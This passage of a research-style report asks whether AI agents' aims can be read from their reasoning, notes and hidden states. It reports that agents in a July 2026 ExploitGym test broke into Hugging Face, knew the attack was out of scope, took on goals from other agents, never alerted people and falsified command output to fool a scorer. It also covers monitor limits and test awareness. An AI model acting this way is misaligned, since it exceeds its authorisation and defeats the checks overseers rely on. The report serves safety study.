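OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. The two findings are compatible, because a model can behave better while giving less evidence of why, but having less evidence makes the reported improvement harder to rely on. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its brief tests were not substantial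 evidence either way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results reinforce the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

### A disputed cause

Press reports before the release said Astra uses a looped transformer, which would let it do more computation before each token. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research say the cause of the decline in monitorability is unclear, but that public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood replies that the models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. Astra could then still be two or three times as deep as those models.

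OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain a related change, Astra's increased control over its own chain of thought. When AISI asked models to follow a constraint on how they reason, Astra did so in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI found that this control grew during reinforcement learning and correlated with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, but it is still investigating why. OpenAI's statement about architecture does not directly contradict Redwood's remark, which concerns monitorability as a whole rather than control specifically.

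The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. Like ordinary layers, reused layers add hidden computation before each token, and a model that does more of this computation may need fewer written steps. Making a model larger would have the same effect. On this view, reusing layers might explain part of the decline in written reasoning without being a special threat to it.

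Adding loops does not seem to have a uniform effect on how well small looped models can be monitored. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, at four, six and eight loops. Scores for a monitor that read the chain of thought stayed relatively stable on five kinds of task as the loops increased. They fell on tasks from logic, science and engineering, but only when the researchers pushed the models to conceal something. For a monitor that saw only actions, the score on one judgment task fell from 93.5% at four loops to 31.8% at eight in the smaller model, but rose from 95.6% to 98.7% in the larger one. Both models are much smaller than Astra.

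DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a whole block of text, called a canvas, instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though its chains of thought were shorter, which would normally lower a monitorability score. Its answers in these tests spanned many canvases, each building on the text of those before it, and that text may have kept the reasoning visible.

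Many safety researchers worry less about Astra itself than about what it could lead to. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared OpenAI would make looped designs normal and other companies would take them further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Pachocki and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who both signed the 2025 paper, are now on opposite sides of the disagreement (TNW, 2026).

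### Reading text written in shorthand

Even when an agent's reasoning is written down, a reader has to be able to follow it. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its two predecessors. Readers can generally understand its raw reasoning, but unclear phrases are more frequent. AISI expects that context would explain some of these phrases but not all. Its analysis covered single exchanges, and it has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible in later turns of a longer task. Those later turns matter most for checking whether an agent still has an earlier objective.

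A monitor may not have access to a model's reasoning even when that reasoning is readable. Outside users often receive only a summary, and in AISI's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity runs. A monitor that relied on them would have had little to read for much of those runs.

Researchers also disagree about what legibility means. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some earlier work tests whether a person can follow the reasoning by using an AI judge in that person's place. Text can read smoothly but omit a crucial step that only a strong model, such as a strong judge, could fill in. Legible then means legible to a reader as capable as the author, which is less useful when weaker models or people have to supervise stronger ones.

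Suppose the cloud-bill agent writes "vol-7 ok per Mon" on Tuesday. Another copy of the model might correctly take this to mean that Monday's inventory showed the snapshots were backups, so it is fine to leave them alone. An engineer might think Monday's inventory cleared the snapshots for deletion, even though the words are ordinary and the note may have worked well for the agent.

### From chains of thought to notes

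Nearly all of this evidence concerns reasoning written during a task, but an agent's objective must persist across many calls. Notes differ from chains of thought in ways that affect both parts of Korbak and colleagues' argument.

An agent has more need to store information in text when its work is split across calls. A model needs its chain of thought only for reasoning too long to fit in one forward pass, but it needs notes for any fact from an earlier call that it can't recover elsewhere, even one as simple as "20%". A call that starts from the notes alone also lacks the earlier call's KV cache, so even a cryptic phrase in the notes has to make sense without the unwritten results stored there. This should push agents towards more explicit notes, as long as training or prompting gives them a reason to write notes that later calls can use.

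The break between calls weakens the case that an agent's reasoning must appear in its notes, because the next call can reach the same conclusion again from the same facts. Wednesday's agent could read the second summary and decide on deletion in a single pass. The decision would never have been in the notes, so reading them on Tuesday night could not have revealed it. The more a model can work out without writing, the sparser its notes can be. Astra's results on maths problems are therefore relevant to notes too, though solving competition problems differs from reconstructing an aim.

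Notes may also be under more pressure to look good. Developers of reasoning models usually avoid grading the chain of thought, but a notes file is something the agent produces, often where users can see it. If training rewards files that look careful and well behaved, the agent may learn to write notes that leave out awkward motives but still serve their purpose. If training instead rewards notes only for helping the next session succeed, it doesn't push the agent towards reassuring language, but only the model's habit of writing like a person keeps the notes readable.

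It is also unclear which of OpenAI's monitoring results should apply to an agent's notes. An agent usually saves a note by running a command, so OpenAI's monitor that is given only actions would receive the note, and the one given only the chain of thought would not. The action-only monitor did much worse overall, but its input was mostly answers and tool calls, which the model had no reason to fill with explanations. Notes are meant to be informative, so that monitor's score is probably a poor guide to how much a reader could learn from a good set of them.

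The monitors in these studies also had an easier job than the engineer because they were given a specific question, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer, and the researchers already knew the correct reply. Someone auditing an agent after several days may not know which objective to ask about. AISI could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability in agentic tasks, so its results do not establish how the changes in Astra affect such an audit.

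A more direct test would start with two groups of agents on the cloud-bill job, one that follows the ban on deleting backups and one that doesn't. The researchers would stop every agent on Tuesday night and give a reader only their notes. The reader would say what each agent was trying to achieve, then predict whether it would delete the snapshots. On Wednesday the researchers would restart the agents from the same notes and give them a chance to delete the snapshots. If the reader predicted the deletions but misidentified the aims, the notes would be enough to warn of a deletion but not to decide what to repair. To find out whether the notes or the weights caused the deletions, the researchers could then swap the notes between the groups and repeat Wednesday's test.

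## What did readable records reveal after the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators used the agents' messages and reasoning to work out what the agents were trying to achieve. The investigators could not restart the agents to check their answer, as researchers could in the proposed cloud-bill test.

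The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each had to exploit a specified vulnerability in a target program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but from 8 July some left messages for each other on an internal server. Most were stuck. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

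*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report.

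### The records and how the investigators read them

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which contained roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, often over many millions of tokens.

OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check their coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI then supplied a larger, overlapping set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a probable author. They estimate that the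 final set captures a little over 90% of activity on the board, so missing agents are unlikely to overturn their main conclusions.

Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and the investigators read selected passages themselves. Sol made mistakes, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent sent Hugging Face a malicious code change labelled as routine diagnostics, Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but could not rule out that it had.

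People also misread the text. The messages were strings of capitals and abbreviations that other agents often seemed to understand immediately. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because, after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

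The agents' reasoning suggests that they held a false belief about the scorer. An investigator who saw only their actions would have found them very hard to explain, because the agents spent days breaking into another company's systems even though they already had the answer. Those actions alone might suggest an aim unrelated to the test.

To find out what the agents wanted from Hugging Face, the investigators had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives:

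| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When Sol had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or earlier runs for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. A record of an earlier run might contain a solution, and it might also show how the scorer worked.

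The agents' other behaviour also led Wijk and colleagues to conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. Many agents were already confident that their task had no solution, so they had little reason to look for one. By 10 July, most messages on the board were about how to fool the scorer. Some agents set up scripts to send the others information about the scorer after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help the senders.

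OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, though it also says that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the flag. This difference in emphasis may partly reflect timing. The search for Hugging Face credentials began on 9 July, when one agent wanted a restricted dataset of earlier runs on a related test. Hundreds of agents joined two days later, and the classification covers only agents that joined then.

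Even the agents' reasoning doesn't always contain a definite aim. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack hoped to find logs from earlier attempts, which it thought might contain "novel exploration" even if those attempts had failed.

### Objectives that came from other agents

One agent wrote in its reasoning, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, one of which is agents adopting goals from one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. That coordinator had taken over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task and a smaller remaining budget.

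The board therefore served the group as a notes file serves a single agent. It carried objectives to agents that had not started with them, and kept those objectives available when an agent lost its own history. After a technical reset erased part of one agent's transcript, the agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.

Some agents put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks by volunteering for experiments that were likely to end their runs. One reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but after another agent pressured it, it apparently decided to proceed. The investigators did not confirm that it went ahead.

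The records don't show how much of this behaviour came from the messages and how much from the weights. OpenAI believes that training agents to collaborate through an official tool led them to improvise their own channels. Researchers could test this by giving fresh copies of the internal model the same tasks with and without the board. But OpenAI had restricted access to the model after the incident, and the investigators could not query it.

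After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents on ExploitGym compromised systems outside the task. In preliminary tests, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its baseline when agents used the harness and system instruction from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of a simpler research prompt. Instructions probably matter a great deal here, although the comparison also changed the harness.

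### Did the agents know they were breaking the rules?

An agent that breaks a rule may have forgotten it, misunderstood it or knowingly disregarded it. In this incident, the agents' reasoning is strong evidence that they knowingly disregarded it. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Restating the rule, which helps after a bad compaction, might have done little for these agents. The investigators found such statements often, but they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for them, so they can't say exactly how common the statements were.

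A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person. None of them did.

The agents also tampered with their own records. At least 96 transcripts contain false output for some commands. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This statement is hard to reconcile with the false output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the two findings concern different logs.

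According to the agents' reasoning, they wanted to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. This finding is less certain than the tampering itself, because it depends on Sol not having missed or played down such reasoning. However, the agents seemed not to care whether anyone saw their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could also have read them. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, that practice helped make the records informative.

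The agents' final intentions remain unknown. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators do not know why. These agents probably never submitted their work, so nobody saw how they would have used what they learned about the scorer.

### Who read the records, and when?

Neither report describes anyone reading the agents' reasoning during the attack. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought before, but mainly when its staff used coding agents, not in research tests like this one.

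OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the messages. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board during training. On 27 June, responders to a security alert linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Readable text had reached people who could have raised the alarm, but they did not recognise what it meant for the agents' aims.

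Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, a day after a security tool flagged unusual system activity. The METR and Redwood investigators began work on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitor would handle an unfamiliar incident.

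### What if the agents had exchanged vectors?

The following two cases are hypothetical, not findings from either investigation. In the first, the agents leave each other vectors but still reason in text. In the second, they also reason in vectors, and only their commands and the results are readable.

| Conclusion | Messages in vectors, reasoning in text | Messages and reasoning in vectors |
|---|---|---|
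| About 700 agents joined the attack | Survives, because their commands show it | Survives, though borderline cases would be harder to classify |
| About 1,200 agents communicated | Survives if logs show who wrote and read each entry | Survives on the same condition |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Mostly survives, since the classification used each agent's reasoning | Much weaker |
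| They wrongly believed the scorer would check their methods | Survives | Probably lost |
| They knew the attack was out of scope | Survives | Lost, though their instructions would still be readable |
| They took on each other's goals | Partly survives, where agents restated requests in their reasoning | Reduced to a pattern of who acted after reading whose entry |
| They falsified records to fool the scorer | Survives | The falsification would be visible, but not whom it was meant to fool |

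In the second case, investigators might well have misjudged the motive. The agents copied private files from a related benchmark, which looks like stealing answers. The scripts that collected information about the scorer would suggest a different aim, but without the agents' reasoning it would be hard to tell which aim mattered more. The falsified records would probably look like an attempt to hide from people.

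Investigators could try to decode the vectors with probes, but building and testing probes normally requires access to the model. In July, OpenAI had closed off access to that model. Wijk and colleagues could still read its messages and reasoning, because reading text doesn't require the weights.

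## What plans and goals have been found in recurrent game-playing agents?

If the Hugging Face agents had reasoned in vectors, the investigators would have had to decode those vectors to learn the agents' goals. One of the most thorough attempts to decode a recurrent agent's state was made on a much smaller system, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have read the network's future moves from its hidden state and worked out much of how it produces them. They have had more trouble finding an objective in that state, partly because playing the game doesn't require the network to store one.

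### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player moves around a warehouse and has to get every box onto a target square. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. In training, the agent gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

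Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them from that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through all of them three times, called ticks, before each move.

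Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024; *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*) trained a copy with 1.29 million parameters for 2 billion steps. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels and 77% of medium-difficulty ones. Its state persists from move to move, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. A chain of computation can therefore pass through nine layers per move, or 270 over a typical 30-move solution, without being written out as text. As with continuous thoughts, the depth grows with the product of layers and steps.

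The agent is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a way to simulate what a move would do. Guez and colleagues argued that it learns to plan anyway, and part of their evidence was that it solves more levels when it has extra time to think. Researchers give it this time by repeatedly showing it the opening position and ignoring the moves it chooses. In the 2024 replication, six of these thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points. But extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so researchers also looked inside the network.

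### Reading future moves from the state

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3). For each square, they used probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never".

Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square. It did far better than a probe that received the raw board, so the network had computed something that was not easy to read from the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of a plan at the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow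 was sometimes missing.

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels, where greedy play fails. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of real cases found. A perfect score is 100.

| Probe | What it predicts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | Which way a box will next move from each square | 86.4 |
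| Next box | Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 |
| Agent direction | Which way the agent will next leave each square | 72.3 |
| Next target | Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 |

The box-direction probe also correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe for the next target, the closest thing in the table to a short-term aim, scored much lower. The scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because the next-target probe has to pick one square from the whole board.

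Thinking time made the decoded plans longer and more accurate, as expected if the network were still working them out. The agent also seems to have learned to give itself this time by sometimes walking in a circle early in a level, without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. On hard levels, its plans were less accurate when it began a circle (F1 of 51) than at similar moments in other games (68), and they then improved about 60% faster. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles.

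Someone who saw only the moves would probably take these circles for mistakes. The circling is also hard to detect from the agent's state, since a probe trained to do so scored only 31. The network may therefore have learned a useful habit without representing it explicitly.

### A readable plan need not be a remembered one

A probe can find a plan in a network that has no memory. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, an image-processing network that keeps no information between moves, and decoded its future box moves with an F1 of 84.5. The ResNet works out a plan each time it sees the board. A high probe score therefore shows that a plan is present at that moment, but not that the network carried it over from an earlier one.

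The DRC relies on the plan it carries from step to step. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that wiping the stored plan at each step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for wiping the rest of the hidden state. The network still received the whole board as input, but it apparently couldn't rebuild a good enough plan in the nine layers of computation before each move.

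The network also stored the plan mainly in its hidden state, rather than in the cell values that LSTMs have for long-term storage. When the researchers replaced the previous step's cell values with averages, the solve rate fell by about 21%, but when they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels. A component's intended purpose is therefore not a reliable guide to where a trained network keeps its memory.

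### Building and pruning a plan

In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the paths that the agent or the boxes will follow. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The earlier probes had also drawn on channels that merely correlated with the plan, so they were a less accurate guide to what drives the moves.

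Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later move until the agent has made the earlier one, and the later move then transfers to a short-term channel.

The researchers traced a plan for a box with two equally good routes to its target, one going down and then right, the other right and then down:

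1. By the second tick before the first move, the layers that process the board image have activated the "down" and "right" channels near the box and the target. Parts of both routes are visible, and the two directions are about equally strong at the box's own square.
2. Sets of weights called plan-extension kernels lengthen the routes square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Some kernels continue in a straight line, and weaker ones turn corners. Negative values at walls and targets stop the routes from running on.
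3. At each square, short-term channels for different directions suppress one another. By the third tick before the second move, "down" has won at the box's square, because the weights reinforce it slightly more than "right".
4. The kernels keep extending and stabilising the surviving route until the second tick before the third move, while the other route fades.

The two routes are equally good, and the network chooses "down" because of a small imbalance in its weights. An overseer who assumed that every choice served the agent's goal would look in the puzzle for a reason that isn't there.

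The same kernels can also remove a route that fails. In a larger level, the network extended a route backwards from the target to a junction. From there the route continued straight, because the straight-line kernels are stronger, then turned a corner and ran into a wall. The kernels spread the wall's negative value back along the route, weakening the route all the way back to the junction. The other branch then became active and joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the wall's values positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

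Four other networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and kernels, so this method of planning is not specific to one training run. The explanation does not cover what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent's method strongly resembles parallelised bidirectional search, which extends several routes at once from both ends. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists of examples. In one, the agent first plans an obvious route for a box, then switches to a longer one because the first is blocked. In another, it changes which target it intends a box for.

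The 2024 study defined search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for those values and didn't find them. A probe could recover the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly from the whole board, but probably by counting the squares on the agent's planned path, since each step reduces the reward by the same amount. Probes on single squares showed no sign of separate scores for rival plans. The levels that needed more thinking were not reliably those where A*, a standard search algorithm, examined more positions. The researchers had low confidence in their conclusion that the network does not search, because it might search in a way their tests missed.

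The 2025 results bring the two positions closer. Rival routes exist side by side, and the network picks between them by the strength of their activations. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these activations work somewhat like a value function, which scores how good each action is, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. However, the activations don't measure what training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, but long routes don't have weaker activations than short ones. Short routes usually win because they connect box and target sooner. When the researchers gave a 13-square route a head start over a 7-square one, the network chose the longer route.

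Whether this counts as search depends on whether a race between routes counts as evaluating them. The network explores alternatives and drops the ones that fail, which seems to be enough for Bush and colleagues' definition. None of the three studies shows it predicting the outcome of each complete plan and choosing the best, as the stricter definition requires. How to describe this kind of network remains unsettled even among these three papers, which share a co-author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

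The network seems to choose between routes through a race, so an overseer trying to learn its preferences would need to know which routes are competing, how far each has got and how the weights favour one direction over another. If the network instead stored a score for each plan, the overseer could read its preferences from the scores.

### Where is the Sokoban agent's goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues present their network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Even if that description is right, the hidden state does not have to carry the goal, because the weights make targets attractive and walls unattractive in every level. In the terms used for the cloud-bill agent, the drive to fill targets is a disposition.

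The state does contain the targets' locations, which a single channel marked with an F1 of 97.8 in the 2024 study. But the targets are visible at every step, so the network can recompute their locations from the board each time instead of remembering them. Similarly, if the cloud-bill agent received Monday's instruction again with every tool result, finding the instruction in its activations on Wednesday would not show that the agent had remembered it.

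Finding a stored plan doesn't show that an agent represents its overall goal either. In one level, the agent keeps putting a box on a target, removing it and putting another box on the same target, and it never finishes the level. Each push makes sense as part of a plan to fill that target. A probe could correctly read the next few pushes from the agent's state without showing whether that state also represented the aim of filling all four targets.

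To test whether a network can carry an objective, researchers need a task where information the network needs disappears from view. This network never had to remember the targets in training, so hiding them partway through a level would not be a fair test.

### Remembering which way to turn

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) used one such task, the T-Maze, in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. The agent walks along a corridor to a crossroads, then turns up or down to reach a treasure. Only its first observation shows which way the treasure lies, so in a corridor of length 50 it must remember this for about 50 steps.

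The researchers compared the network's hidden state with the belief an ideal observer would hold, meaning the probability of each possible situation given everything the agent has seen and done:

b<sub>t</sub>(s) = p(s | o<sub>0</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here s is a possible situation, and o and a are the observations and actions so far. They then estimated the mutual information between the hidden state h and the belief b, which is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about b:

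I(h; b) = H(b) − H(b | h)

H, the uncertainty in bits, rose during training along with the agents' rewards. No agent with H below 5 bits achieved the maximum reward.

Most of those bits concern the agent's position. The maze has 51 positions and two possible treasure locations, which makes 102 situations, or log<sub>2</sub> 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. Position accounts for up to 5.67 bits and the treasure's side for 1. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, so if the estimate is accurate, at least 0.8 bits must concern the treasure's side, which is consistent with the agents' success at the crossroads.

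In another test, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. During training, the hidden state lost information about these variables and gained information about the maze. But with four such variables, it still held more bits about them than about the maze. The amount of information a state holds about something is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters to the agent. An objective may take up only one bit, such as which side the treasure is on, in a state that holds much other information.

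These measurements show that the information is present, but not where it is stored or how the network uses it. They also concern a belief more than an objective, because the weights make the agent seek the treasure, while the state only encodes the treasure's location.

### Remembering which task to do

Meta-reinforcement learning comes closer to a stored objective. It trains an agent on a family of related tasks so that the agent can quickly work out which one it faces. *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) studies an LSTM agent in a corridor with the goal at either the left or right end. The agent sees only its position and latest reward. It searches for the goal in the first round, carries its hidden state into the second, and then goes straight to the goal.

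In a simpler task, only one of two levers gives a reward, and it does so every time. The agent picks a lever at random, then uses the rewarding one for the remaining nine tries. What it sees between rounds doesn't identify the correct lever or the correct end of the corridor, so it must remember which one is correct.

To find out what the hidden state contributes, Alver and Precup trained a second agent whose state they reset after every round. From the second round on, they told this agent which task it was in. It learned at a similar rate to the first agent and ended up behaving the same way. They conclude that the first agent's hidden state carries a belief about which task the agent faces.

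The experiment shows that the hidden state can serve as a task label, but the researchers did not decode a label from it. The state might hold an objective, such as "the goal is on the left", or only a plan, such as "go left". Both always lead to the same moves in a straight corridor, so telling them apart would require a maze where the old route to the goal could be blocked.

Such a state is also limited in what it can specify. Alver and Precup mention another team's simulated robot, which had trained to run forwards and couldn't learn to run backwards from experience stored in its hidden state because, they explain, running backwards was not among its training tasks. On this account, the state selects among tasks the weights already support. A latent record of the ban on deleting backups would then steer the cloud-bill agent only if its training had taught it to follow such bans.

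### Decoding subgoals

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) decoded something more like a goal. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured locations in a set order, then trained two networks to predict each agent's next action. The recordings contained the agents' observations and actions, but not their destinations. They trained a transformer on agents in a grid world and a state-space model on a simulated four-legged robot.

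Probes could identify the current subgoal from the transformer's activations, and worked best from the middle layers onwards. They assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the agent took more steps towards it. The network had therefore learned to infer where an agent was going, although it was trained only to predict the next action and observation. For the state-space model, the evidence comes from steering it towards chosen subgoals.

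The decoded subgoal belongs to the agent whose actions the network is predicting. A network can represent another agent's goal without adopting it. The difference is smaller when the network's predictions control a body, because the network then carries out the actions it predicts for an agent with that goal. Kobayashi and colleagues used the networks this way. By activating one subgoal after another, they got the networks to complete longer tasks than any in their training.

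As with the ResNet, decoding alone doesn't show that the network carried the subgoal from one step to the next, because a transformer can recompute it each time from the earlier steps in its context.

Like the monitors that read chains of thought, the probes only had to detect something specified in advance, in this case which of the known subgoals the agent was pursuing. The engineer might be able to use a similar probe to check whether the cloud-bill agent's state still contained the ban on deleting backups, but not to discover what other aims the agent had.

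## What has been read out of continuous thoughts?

The Sokoban network learned to play one game, whereas the cloud-bill agent has to follow an instruction written in English. Coconut and CODI, which reason in continuous thoughts, are closer to that agent because they are language models. Researchers have asked whether these thoughts contain reasoning steps that people would recognise, and whether the models rely on those steps. They have mostly used short maths and logic problems, which test calculation more than the ability to keep to an objective.

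### Four tools on one sum

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, give an example from a Coconut model built on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small. The model has to work out how long Carmen spends solving 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. A written solution would be 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. The model answers 70 after six continuous thoughts, without writing any of these steps.

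The simplest way to look inside is vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. A language model normally multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix W to get a score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers apply the same step to a continuous thought h:

p = softmax(Wh)

For Carmen's puzzles, the model feeds the first six states back as input and computes the seventh after receiving the sixth.

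| Hidden state | Numbers among its three most probable tokens | Matching part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | Numbers for the first product |
| 2 | 30, −20, 20 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 3 | None | None |
| 4 | 5, 8 | Numbers for the second product |
| 5 | 40, 7.0, 44 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| 6 | 30 | The first product again |
| 7 | 70, 74 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

A probe can find numbers that the projection misses, even if the hidden state stores them in a form that doesn't resemble any token. Researchers would train the probe on thousands of problems to predict the first product from the second hidden state.

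To test whether the model uses the 30, researchers can replace the state that contains it. Suppose that in another version of the problem Carmen solves 4 crosswords, so the first product is 40 and the total is 80. The researchers run the model on this version and copy its second hidden state into the original run. If the model takes the first product from that state, its answer should change from 70 to 80. If it still answers 70, it probably got the 30 from somewhere else, such as the question, which is still in its context.

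The last tool is a measure of the effect. The flip rate is the share of problems on which the answer changes. A finer measure is the change in the log-probability of an answer y:

Δ = log p(y | changed states) − log p(y | original states)

If the replacement lowers the probability of "70" from 0.8 to 0.6, Δ is log 0.75, or about −0.29, even though the model still outputs "70".

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues applied these tools to a small CODI model. On three-step maths problems, they found that the model stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six vectors. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined CODI on chains of polynomial calculations. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, it found intermediate results in problems with fewer than three steps.

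### Do the vectors encode recognisable steps?

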